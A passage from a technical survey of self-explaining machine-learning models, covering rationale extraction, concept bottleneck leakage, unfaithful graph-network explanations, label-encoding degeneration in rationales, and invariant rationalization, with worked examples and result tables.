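| Yes-or-no questions | 20% | 4% | 22% | 63.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Results of medical trials | 20% | 10% | 20% | 44.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 |

Control of length is clearly better, and the gains in prediction are modest. Human-overlap F1 rose by one to five points on these tasks, and by far more when models were trained on human-marked rationales. When Paranjape and colleagues replaced the bottleneck penalty with marked rationales for a quarter of the training examples, overlap rose from 42.7 to 63.9 for factual claims and from 24.9 to 54.0 for reading comprehension.

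### Selecting without random draws

In Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, chance plays no part in the selection. The extractor gives each word a score s_t, and a further layer finds the mask that maximizes

Σ s_t m_t + r Σ m_t m_{t+1} − ½ Σ m_t²

with entries between 0 and 1 whose sum stays within a budget. The term with r rewards selecting neighboring words. The squared term makes the solution shift gradually with the scores. Suppose the budget is one word, r is zero and three words score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The best mask is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second score rises to 0.72, the mask becomes 0.59, 0.41 and 0, so there is an exact gradient and nothing to estimate. After training, multiplying the scores by a large number turns the mask into a nearly all-or-nothing choice. The solver comes from Niculae and Martins (2020), in *LP-SparseMAP*. It is slower: a pass through the 25,000-review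 IMDB film collection took 600 seconds, against 120 for HardKuma.

Guerreiro and Martins trained each method five times from different random starting points. The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax models tended toward selecting everything or nothing, so for those they forced a fixed length at test time by taking the highest-scoring words. Averages over the five runs were:

| Method | Film sentences, label F1 | Hotel reviews, label F1 | Beer, squared error | Beer, human-overlap F1 | Hotels, human-overlap F1 |
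|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 76 | 66 | 0.018 | 19 | 16 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 70 | 83 | 0.026 | 27 | 36 |
| HardKuma | 80 | 90 | 0.019 | 37 | 52 |
| SPECTRA | 80 | 91 | 0.017 | 61 | 37 |
| Full text | 83 | 87 | 0.019 | – | – |

SPECTRA's budget was 20% of the words for the film sentences, 15% for hotels and 10% for beer. HardKuma selected 15%, 9% and 8% on average, respectively. SPECTRA predicts about as well as a model given the full text, and its results vary little between runs.

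The variation among HardKuma's five runs on the beer data matters more for faithful explanation. The squared error stayed between 0.016 and 0.020, while overlap with human marks ranged from 0 to 90. Some runs selected no text, which would have been hard to detect from the errors alone. Forcing the Gumbel-softmax model to select one unbroken stretch of text improved its overlap on the beer data from 27 to 42 but worsened its error from 0.026 to 0.043.

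Accuracy also does not always show how long a rationale should be. In a single run per budget, SPECTRA's label F1 on IMDB was 0.891 whether it could select 2% or 20% of the words. On the much shorter film sentences, reducing the budget from 20% to 2% lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.58.

In another experiment by Guerreiro and Martins, the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and selects matching words as its rationale. A model with ordinary training got almost all the pairs wrong in which the sentences shared words but the second did not follow. After Guerreiro and Martins added 30,000 such examples to the training data, the model got practically all such pairs right. The selected matches looked much the same in both models, so the rationale did not show that the predictor now used them differently.

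### One network for several jobs

*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) handles all aspects of a beer in one model, because a separate model for each is wasteful. The model is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly mix information between words. The text starts with a special marker for each aspect. From a certain layer on, the model uses the Gumbel-softmax to delete, for each aspect, the words irrelevant to it. The loss combines cross-entropy with penalties for missing a target selection rate and for scattered selections.

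At selection rates of 13 to 17%, human-overlap F1 on the beer reviews averaged 88.8, compared with 65.6 for the 2016 design, while average accuracy was almost the same (86.5% and 86.4%). Some of the improvement in overlap probably comes from pretraining, since an earlier pretrained model that also deletes words layer by layer had already reached an F1 of 86.5. The design also weakens the guarantee that deleted words cannot affect the prediction, because the remaining words' representations already contain information from them when deletion begins.

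Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, combine the extractor and predictor in a single transformer. It reads the full text and returns a label, along with a score for each word and each possible label. To train the scores, they make two altered copies of the text, one with the low-scoring words faded out by blending them into a neutral filler, and the other with the high-scoring words faded out. The same network classifies both copies, and training favors scores that lead it to the correct label on the first copy but not on the second. Because the fading is gradual, training needs no sampling. Training also never adjusts the network to classify the altered copies better, so the rationale has to fit the classifier. In the 2016 design, the classifier also learns to fit the rationale.

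On film reviews this model's label F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.930 for the two-network design and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small lead over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between runs. They also tested comprehensiveness by removing the highest-scoring words in steps. The probability of the correct label fell by an average of 0.85 for their model and 0.21 for the two-network design. A large difference is expected because their training rewards something very similar, but the test does measure more than whether the selected words suffice for an accurate prediction. But their model loses the guarantee that made the two-network design attractive. Its classifier reads every word, so changing a word outside the rationale can change the prediction.

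## 2018 to 2021: self-explaining networks built on concepts and prototypes

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) noted that the 2016 model Jaakkola co-designed shows what its predictor uses but not how it uses it. Their network's last step multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, a sum short enough to check by hand. Other researchers built networks that compare an input with typical examples, called prototypes, or that first predict concepts people have named.

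### A sum whose weights depend on the input

A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, which makes it readable but too simple for images. The self-explaining neural network keeps the sum but lets neural networks compute everything in it:

f(x) = θ₁(x) h₁(x) + θ₂(x) h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x) hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for this input. The explanation is the list of concept values and weights.

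Writing the score as a weighted sum of concepts does not by itself guarantee a faithful explanation. Suppose a digit classifier has two concepts, a diagonal stroke with the value 0.8 and a horizontal bar with the value 0.5, and its score for "7" is 0.40. The weights 0.5 and 0 produce that score (0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.40), and so do the weights 0 and 0.8 (0 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40). The first pair attributes the whole score to the stroke, while the second attributes it to the bar. Training for accuracy cannot choose between these explanations because the prediction is the same.

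Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty that makes each weight behave like a derivative, the rate at which the score changes with the concept. Suppose the classifier in the example multiplies the two concepts (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40). The derivatives are then 0.5 for the stroke and 0.8 for the bar, so raising the bar's value by 0.1 raises the score by 0.08, although the first explanation gives the bar no weight. The penalty is the length of the difference between the derivatives and the weights, which is 0.8 for the first explanation and 0.5 for the second. No valid weights bring it to zero, because using the derivatives as weights would give a score of 0.80 instead of 0.40. The penalty can reach zero only if the network computes a different function, such as 0.3h₁ + 0.32h₂ for images like this one, which also gives 0.40. The penalty therefore changes the model as well as its explanations,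 making the model nearly linear around each input.

In general the concepts are themselves functions of the pixels, so the penalty compares derivatives with respect to the pixels:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ Jₕ(x)‖

∇ₓf holds the derivatives of the score, and Jₕ holds those of the concepts. The full loss is the prediction error plus λL_θ plus a term for learning the concepts. The last term is smaller when another network can reconstruct the input from the concept values and when few concepts are active at once. The concepts are learned without labels, so after training a person interprets each one by looking at the images with the highest values for it.

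### Explicitness, faithfulness and stability

The network was meant to give explicit, faithful and stable explanations. Explanations are explicit if people can understand them immediately, faithful if the weights reflect the concepts' true importance, and stable if similar inputs get similar explanations.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged explicitness by inspecting examples. On MNIST's handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylized 2s. To test faithfulness, they set one weight at a time to zero and checked whether zeroing the largest weights lowered the probability of the predicted class the most. But setting a weight to zero removes exactly one term from the sum, so the test can succeed even if the concept means nothing to a person.

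To measure stability, they searched near each input for the largest change in the weights relative to the change in the concepts. Their network's explanations were much more stable than those from methods that explain a model after training. With some of those methods, adding faint noise to an image of a digit visibly changed the explanation, even though the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001.

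The stability penalty did little harm to accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting, which is a small drop but raises the number of errors by nearly half. On some smaller datasets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy.

However, the penalty stabilizes only the weights. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, made small changes to the pixels of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the weights barely changed. The stability measure misses this because it divides by the change in the concepts, so a large change in the concepts makes the result look *more* stable.

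There is also little evidence that the learned concepts match human ones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained the network on knee x-rays and tested how well its internal values predicted ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for models that had learned the features from labels.

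### Prototypes and labeled concepts

Li and colleagues introduced a prototype network in 2018. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the network converts an image into a list of numbers and measures the list's distance to each learned prototype, which can be displayed as an image. A final layer turns these distances into class scores. Training needs only class labels, so the prototypes are unsupervised in the same sense as the concepts above. The final layer uses the same weights for every input, so the network gets a perfect stability score. Yet Zheng and colleagues were able to alter an image of a 2 so that the nearest prototype was a 0 while the prediction remained 2.

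Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, learn their concepts with supervision. Koh and colleagues trained one network to predict concepts that people had labeled in every training example, and a second network to predict the final label from those concepts alone. For the x-rays, the final label was a grade of arthritis severity from 0 to 3. The concept labels make the explanation readable from the start and let a user correct it. When the researchers replaced two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

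The two networks can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's predictions after that network has been trained. In joint training, both networks learn at once, and the loss adds the errors on the concepts to the error on the label. Joint training gave an error of 0.418 on the x-rays, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network without concepts.

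### Label information in the decimals

A predicted concept is usually a number with many decimals, so it can also encode information other than the concept, a problem called *concept leakage*. For example, if the true value for bone spurs is 2, the first network can output 1.9 when the arthritis is mild and 2.1 when it is severe. Both values are nearly correct for the concept, but the second network can use the difference to predict the severity.

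Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the bottleneck carries information beyond its concepts. For each of the ten x-ray concepts, they trained a separate model with only that concept in its bottleneck and compared it with a predictor that received only the concept's true value. A model that uses only the concept should not do much better than this predictor.

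| Input to the final prediction | Typical error in the grade, by concept |
|---|---|
| True value of one concept | 0.59–0.80 |
| One predicted concept, independent training | 0.58–0.79 |
| One predicted concept, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 |
| One predicted concept, joint training | 0.44–0.50 |

With joint training, the best single concept did almost as well as all ten together (0.42). Using that concept's true value instead gave an error of 0.80, so the second network must have relied mostly on information other than the concept.

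Separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize 4s and 5s using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to classify digits as odd or even, given only the first network's two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concepts would have allowed only 50% accuracy. The probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helped the second network distinguish odd digits from even ones.

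Accuracy does not reveal the problem, even when it is measured on the concepts too. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models of artificial data that both predicted about 99% of labels and over 99% of concepts correctly. Given the true concepts in place of the predicted ones, one model lost nothing, while the other fell 30 percentage points short of a predictor trained on true concepts. Their leakage score is

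[I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y)

where c is the true concept and ĉ its predicted value, with negative results set to zero. If the true concept provides 0.12 bits about an evenly split label and the predicted value provides 0.53, the score is 0.41. A low score is not sufficient for a faithful explanation, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four models scored almost zero because it predicted the label directly from the image and bypassed its concepts.

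The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no and train the second network on true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead limits how much information each concept value can carry. Giving concept accuracy more weight in the loss also helps, but Parisini and colleagues found that some leakage remained at every setting. They advise against using a concept model if even the true concepts do not predict the label well.

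Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disagrees, because real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for identifying 200 bird species, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unlabeled values reached 73.3%. The second model's training also penalized wrong predictions made after all the concepts had been corrected, which kept it responsive to corrections. This is a good argument for the model's usefulness, but the extra accuracy of roughly 26 points comes from information outside the named concepts, so the explanation is at best partial, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts.

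### Graphs that display the wrong nodes

Self-explaining models for graphs are closer to word extractors. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a predictor classifies the graph from that subgraph alone. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), the usual objective is the subgraph's mutual information with the label minus a penalty, often for size. This is again the maximum mutual information criterion. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that these models do not guarantee faithfulness, and that faithfulness varies widely between datasets. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) traced part of the problem to the preference for small subgraphs, since the smallest subgraph that separates the classes may omit other causes of the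 prediction. It proposed adding a second channel that learns readable rules.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, proved that the subgraph displayed as an explanation can be entirely irrelevant. In their example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so these two nodes carry no information about the class. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if the graph is positive and the green node if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn that violet means positive. The model then classifies every graph correctly, although its explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the class.

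The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that selection is all or nothing, and that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class. Under these conditions, a solution of this kind is optimal for five published architectures. A size penalty does not prevent this, because an explanation cannot be smaller than a single node.

A common test deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. If only the green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes to count, so the extractor treats this as a tie and selects green again, and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues instead keep the explanation and add back various parts of the rest of the graph. For example, the extractor selects green for a graph with six red nodes and four blue ones. Adding back all four blue nodes but only two red ones makes it select violet,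 and this change shows that the explanation is unfaithful. When the researchers deliberately trained networks to display irrelevant nodes, several established tests failed to detect most of these explanations.

The same failure occurred under ordinary training with settings that favored small explanations. The table shows the share of explanations each test rejected for some of these networks. GSAT, DIR and SMGNN are existing architectures, and the digits and sentences were converted into graphs.

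| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected, new test | Rejected, deletion test | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | Green or violet node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit |
| Film sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | Punctuation, common words |
| Film sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | Emotional words |
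| Film sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

Accuracy on the film sentences varied by only 1.5 points, while the explanations ranged from emotional words to punctuation. The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but training need not produce them, and some networks learned good ones. The new test can reject a faithful explanation because a partly rebuilt graph looks unlike the training data. It also cannot detect unnecessary material, so GSAT passes by selecting the whole sentence.

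Azzolin and colleagues note that word extractors can fail in the same way, by encoding the label in their choice of words. In both cases the predictor receives only what the user sees, so the guarantee about its input holds, but the extractor has already made the decision. Leakage in a concept bottleneck also comes from training that rewards any useful signal, but there the signal is in the exact values, and rounding them removes much of it. Rounding cannot help an extractor whose mask already consists of zeros and ones, because the signal is in which entries are 1.

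## 2019: rationales that signal the label instead of supporting it

A text extractor can decide the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its selection, as the graph extractor does by displaying a green or a violet node. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang, Zhang and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example with two classes, where the full text always determines the label. The extractor selects the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. From the positive beer review *Pleasant ruby color with a brilliant finish. Aroma of caramel*, it would select *caramel*. The predictor can tell that the review is positive because the word has only blanks before it, regardless of what the word means. The predictor is always right and the rationale is as short as possible, but the selected words don't explain why the text has its label.

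In *encoding*, the network that selects words passes the label to the predictor through which words it selects rather than what they mean. *Degeneration* is the training failure in which the two networks settle on trivial signals as rationales, such as a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Yu and colleagues use "degeneration" for both.

### Why accuracy favors a code

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that mistakes are equally common in both classes. One extractor selects honest words, meaning words that are themselves evidence for the label, and they allow the predictor to be right 90% of the time. Another extractor guesses the label from the full text, is right 95% of the time, and signals its guess by selecting the first or the last word. After the signal, the remaining uncertainty about the label is

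H(Y | Z) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits

| Selection | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest words | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Code | 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits |

The maximum mutual information criterion ranks the code first, and switching to it can lower the loss in joint training for accuracy by 0.183 bits per review. The extractor reads the whole review but can pass only a few words to the predictor, so a short selection of real evidence leaves some evidence out, while a code conveys the extractor's conclusion without including any evidence. Tighter length limits increase the code's advantage because they reduce how much evidence the extractor can select, whereas the code needs only one word.

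The gap also exists in real data. On the beer reviews, a classifier given the full text was right 87.6% of the time, and the 2016 design, using 10% of the words, was right 82.1% of the time. Under the same assumptions about errors, these figures correspond to 0.459 and 0.321 bits. If words chosen as real evidence supported the prediction as well as the full text did, the criterion would score them the same as the code, and a penalty per word would then favor the code.

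A code can also convey how certain the extractor's guess is. Suppose the guesses are 99% accurate for half of the reviews and 91% accurate for the rest, so they are still 95% accurate overall. With four positions to choose from, the extractor can signal both its guess and how certain that guess is, which raises the information conveyed from 0.714 to 0.741 bits.

These calculations show which solutions the objective rewards, but training may not reach them. The extractor has to learn to classify texts while the predictor learns to interpret the signal. Yu and colleagues think this joint learning is less likely when the labels are ratings on a fine scale, as in the 2016 experiments.

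### Codes in trained models

To look for degeneration in the 2016 design, Yu and colleagues trained it on passages about appearance alone, with positive and negative labels and a strict limit on rationale length. The extractor mostly selected color words, such as *dark-brown* and *yellow*. Most of these passages begin with the color, so the researchers suspect that the networks used some color words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The evidence is not conclusive, because some colors may really go with higher ratings. The model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text and 80.4% for the remedy described below. The code in the calculation above is selected because it is more accurate, but here the networks seem to have learned a poor code that fitted the training data and worked less well on new reviews.

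Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, show a negative review of a beer's aroma for which the 2016 design selected only a hyphen and predicted correctly. They also planted a code by training the extractor, before joint training on palate ratings, to select or skip the first word according to the label, until it did so correctly for about 75% of the reviews. After the usual joint training, the two networks reached 87.6% accuracy with a human-overlap F1 of only 8.8, compared with 90.0% and 65.5 without the planted code. The experiment shows that joint training will keep a code that is already there, but it does not measure how often codes arise by themselves. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration is more severe when the networks are pretrained language models.

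### Three conditions and a third network

Yu and colleagues set three conditions for a good rationale. Let Z be the selected words and W the words left over.

1. Sufficiency: p(Y | Z) = p(Y | X), where X is the full text.
2. Comprehensiveness: H(Y | W) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h, so the leftover words leave at least h bits more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does.
3. Compactness: Σ m_t ≤ s and Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}| ≤ c, which caps the two quantities that the 2016 design penalizes.

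The first-or-last-word code meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, because nearly the whole review is left out of the rationale and can still be used to predict the label.

To enforce the second condition, the researchers added another predictor, which tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The extractor now has to help one predictor and hinder the other. It minimizes

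L_Z + λ₁ max(0, L_Z − L_W + h) + penalties for length and switches

where L_Z and L_W are the cross-entropies of the two predictors. The middle term, the margin loss, is zero once the leftover predictor does worse than the main one by at least h bits.

With h = 0.4 and λ₁ = 1, the honest selection has a lower total loss than the code, reversing the earlier comparison. For the code, both predictors have a loss of 0.286 bits, so the margin loss is 0.4 and the total is 0.686. If the rest of the review supports only 70% accuracy without the honest words, its loss is 0.881 bits. This exceeds the honest words' loss of 0.469 by more than 0.4, so the honest selection has no margin loss and its total is 0.469. The margin must not be too large, though, because the leftover predictor can always limit its loss to 1 bit by predicting 50%. Honest words that leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty therefore cannot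 achieve a gap above 0.531.

By the accompanying theorem, a selection rule that meets all three conditions is a global optimum of this objective. The proof shows that such a rule minimizes each term separately. If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, their losses equal H(Y | Z) and H(Y | W). No selection can leave less uncertainty about the label than the full text, so L_Z is lowest exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The margin loss is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the penalties are zero exactly when it is compact. However, the theorem assumes that some rule meets all three conditions at once, so it does not identify the best compromise when a few words can never predict the label as well as the full text. It also does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum, and in practice the extractor learned from noisy REINFORCE estimates.

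Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had independently built a similar game for a different purpose, which was to show moderators every personal attack in a Wikipedia comment, not just enough to justify a verdict. Adding the leftover predictor raised F1 overlap with human annotations from 49 to 53, close to the 55 that an average annotator scored against the majority. They also noticed that the masks themselves can reveal the label, since a comment with many masked words probably contained attacks. They therefore trained the leftover predictor with half of the masks swapped between comments with high and low attack scores.

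### An extractor that predicts first

Yu and colleagues made a second change, intended to improve accuracy. The 2016 extractor receives only the text, so it has to find reasons for a label it hasn't been given. In the new design, a classifier trained on the full text first predicts the label, and the extractor receives this prediction together with the text.

Giving the extractor a predicted label makes degeneration more likely if there is no leftover predictor. An ordinary extractor must learn to classify the text before it can signal the label. The new extractor already receives a good guess at the label and only has to encode that guess in the words it selects, which is much easier than finding evidence.

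The researchers tested both changes on full beer reviews, selecting 10% of the words, and on the shorter passages about appearance, selecting eight words on average. For the designs without a leftover predictor, they trained one afterwards to measure what the rationale left out.

| Model | Full reviews, accuracy | Full reviews, precision against human marks | Passages, accuracy | Passages, accuracy from leftover words |
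|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With leftover predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first extractor | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first, with leftover predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Full text | 87.6% | – | 87.1% | – |

Used alone, the label-first extractor predicts nearly as accurately as a model given the full text, but its rationales are by far the worst. On the short passages, predictions from the words it left out were 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% for the words left out by random selection. The label-first extractor therefore removed less evidence than random selection did, although its predictor was right 87.0% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of a code than the color words are.

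The leftover predictor restored most of the precision but lowered accuracy by about one point. It had a smaller effect on the 2016 design, except when the extractor could select 20% of the words, in which case recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. The rationales were still far from comprehensive. The leftover words contained enough evidence to support 73.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for a predictor given no words. Two human evaluators who saw only the leftover words did worse, guessing the sentiment correctly for 58.0% of the passages with the full method and 63.5% with the 2016 design.

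On a task with 19 kinds of relation between two marked words in a sentence, the full method improved accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% and lowered leftover accuracy from 36.8% to 29.1%. It did less well on the AskUbuntu questions, where the rationales were hardly more useful than the leftover words (mean average precision of 48.6 versus 48.4).

### Evidence for each class

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the same four researchers, Chang, Zhang and colleagues, also tried a game without a leftover predictor. Their method selects a separate rationale for each class, like a list of pros and a list of cons. For the positive class, one extractor selects words from positive reviews, and another selects words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives a rationale and estimates whether it came from a positive review. Both extractors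 are trained to make the discriminator classify their rationales as coming from positive reviews. A second group of three networks does the same for the negative class.

A punctuation code fails in this game because the opposing extractor can copy it. Commas are about as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, so if the first extractor selects commas, the second can select them equally often, and the discriminator can't use them to tell the classes apart. But if *brilliant* occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the second extractor can select it in only 5% of negative reviews. If both extractors select it wherever it occurs, and there are equally many reviews of each class, six out of seven rationales containing *brilliant* come from positive reviews. The first extractor therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in its own class.

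Chang and colleagues prove this for texts in which words occur independently of one another within each class and the extractors also select them independently. They conclude that the method will not degenerate. Real reviews violate both assumptions, but the argument about copying plausibly extends beyond them, since an extractor can imitate any trivial pattern available in both classes. The argument does not apply to shortcuts. If good-looking beers also tend to smell good, praise for the smell is more common in positive reviews, and the opposing extractor cannot match it.

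Amazon reviews often mix praise and criticism, and on these the 2019 method raised human-overlap F1 over the 2016 design from 29.5 to 43.6 for books and from 31.3 to 46.4 for electronics. On beer reviews, F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. The researchers note that the extractor sometimes selected words with the right sentiment about the wrong aspect. For example, its evidence against one beer's appearance was "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. Unlike the 2016 design, the method selects the text that best supports each class, whichever class is correct, instead of showing what led to one prediction.

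### Complete, and still a code

The leftover predictor tests whether evidence is missing from the rationale, but not whether the main predictor uses the evidence that is there. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that an extractor can select all the evidence and add a small cue that the predictor relies on instead.

In the worked example, the extractor could select the honest words plus one punctuation mark, a full stop if it predicts positive and a comma if it predicts negative. This lowers the predictor's loss from 0.469 to 0.286 bits. If the missing mark cannot be inferred from the leftover words, they still support only 70% accuracy and the margin loss stays at zero. The total loss therefore also falls to 0.286 bits, and the incentive to encode the label is again 0.183 bits, as large as before the third network was added. The theorem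 does not rule out this rationale, which can meet all three conditions. The punctuation mark even helps it meet the first, which the honest words alone would fail with 90% accuracy.

In Yu and colleagues' method, the leftover text has a blank wherever the extractor selected a word. A cue based on the position of a selected word is therefore easier to catch, because the leftover predictor can detect it from the blanks and the margin loss will penalize it. A blank looks the same whether it replaced a comma or a full stop, though the surrounding words may indicate which is missing. Carton and colleagues use swapped masks to stop blanks from revealing the label, but this also removes the protection against position cues, because the leftover predictor learns to ignore the blanks.

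Comparing rationales with human marks would hardly expose such a cue. Suppose people marked 25 words and the extractor selects only 20 of them, which gives an F1 of 89. If it also selects one comma as a cue, the score falls only to 87. Brinner and Zarrieß say that both 2019 games solve only "in part" the problem of an extractor that makes the decision itself. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites the argument that some of the remedies cannot guarantee that degeneration will not occur.

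## 2020: rationales that follow misleading correlations in the data

An extractor can select a bad rationale without using any code, because the most predictive words may be a shortcut. *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a legal example. A man punches another in a trivial dispute, and the victim falls, hits his head and later dies in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter, but intentional homicide is more common in the data and usually appears with words about violence and death. A model can therefore predict well by relying on those words and ignoring the passages that point to negligence.

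Chang and colleagues accept in *Invariant Rationalization* that such a rationale can still be faithful. The problem is that joint training for accuracy taught the model to use a misleading correlation, and testing its accuracy on similar cases does not reveal this.

### Three parts of a review that predict equally well

Chang and colleagues explain the problem with a small probabilistic model. The label is a beer's smell rating, and the review has three parts, each either positive or negative. The words about smell influence the rating. The rating in turn influences the overall verdict, since a beer that smells good gets more praise. The words about palate, meaning how the beer feels in the mouth, have no direct connection with the rating but depend on the other two parts. The example uses these probabilities:

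1. The smell words are positive in half of the reviews, and the rating agrees with them 90% of the time.
2. The overall verdict agrees with the rating 90% of the time.
3. If the smell words and the verdict agree, the palate words agree with both. Otherwise the palate words are positive or negative with equal probability.

Among reviews with a positive rating, the smell words and the verdict are both positive in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and disagree in 18%. The palate words are positive in all of the 81% and half of the 18%, for a total of 90%. Each of the three parts therefore predicts the rating with 90% accuracy and carries 0.531 bits of information about it. Only the smell words are a reason for the rating, but the maximum mutual information criterion scores all three the same. A penalty per word would favor the shortest part, which could easily be the verdict.

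The leftover predictor, introduced in 2019 to stop the extractor from signaling the label through its choice of text, can make rationales more likely to follow misleading correlations. It penalizes the extractor for leaving out any text that predicts the label, including shortcuts.

### Two predictors, one of which receives the environment

A single dataset of this kind contains nothing that distinguishes the smell words from the rest. Chang and colleagues therefore add information about where each review comes from. An *environment* is a part of the data, such as the reviews of one brand, in which the contents of the reviews have their own frequencies. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, a method for training ordinary classifiers that assumes the relation between the real reason and the label is the same in every environment.

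Suppose that in a second environment the smell words are positive in 60% of reviews instead of 50%, with all the other rules unchanged. The table shows how often the rating agrees with each part:

| Part of the review | First environment | Second, when the part is positive | Second, when the part is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell words | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall verdict | 90% | 92.6% | 86.7% |
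| Palate words | 90% | 91.2% | 88.3% |

Positive ratings are more common in the second environment, so a positive verdict is more often right and a negative one more often wrong. Only the smell words predict the rating equally well in both environments. Invariant rationalization looks for the rationale Z with the most information about the label Y, on the condition that the environment E adds nothing once Z is known:

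H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Three networks approximate this. The extractor selects a rationale and passes it to two predictors, one of which also receives the environment. Let L be the cross-entropy of the predictor that receives only the rationale, and L_E that of the predictor that receives both. Each predictor minimizes its own loss, while the extractor minimizes

L + λ max(0, L − L_E)

plus the usual penalties for length and scattered selections. The extractor thus helps one predictor and tries to make the other's extra information useless. Training alternates between the extractor and the predictors.

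If half of the reviews come from each environment, the overall verdict leaves 0.4673 bits of uncertainty about the rating and the smell words leave 0.4690, so the verdict scores slightly better under the ordinary criterion. Knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty to 0.4656 bits for the verdict and doesn't change it for the smell words. With λ = 10, the verdict's penalty is 0.017 bits, which is enough to reverse the order. But the 0.0017-bit reduction would be very hard to detect in a few thousand reviews, so in practice the environments need to differ much more than these two do.

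Chang and colleagues also prove that selecting the smell words minimizes the loss in the worst test environment, where an adversary may change any frequencies in the data but must preserve the link between the smell words and the rating. The proof assumes the structure of the example, enough data, sufficiently flexible predictors and training that reaches the best solution.

### Planted punctuation and correlated ratings

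The researchers tested the method on a known shortcut by adding commas and full stops to the start of sentences in film reviews. They split the training reviews at random into two environments. Commas went with positive reviews and full stops with negative ones 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. A predictor given one such mark has an average loss of 0.72 bits if it isn't told the environment and 0.68 bits if it is, a much larger gap than in the example above. The marks were uninformative in the validation data, which was used for choosing settings, and mostly pointed to the wrong label in the test data.

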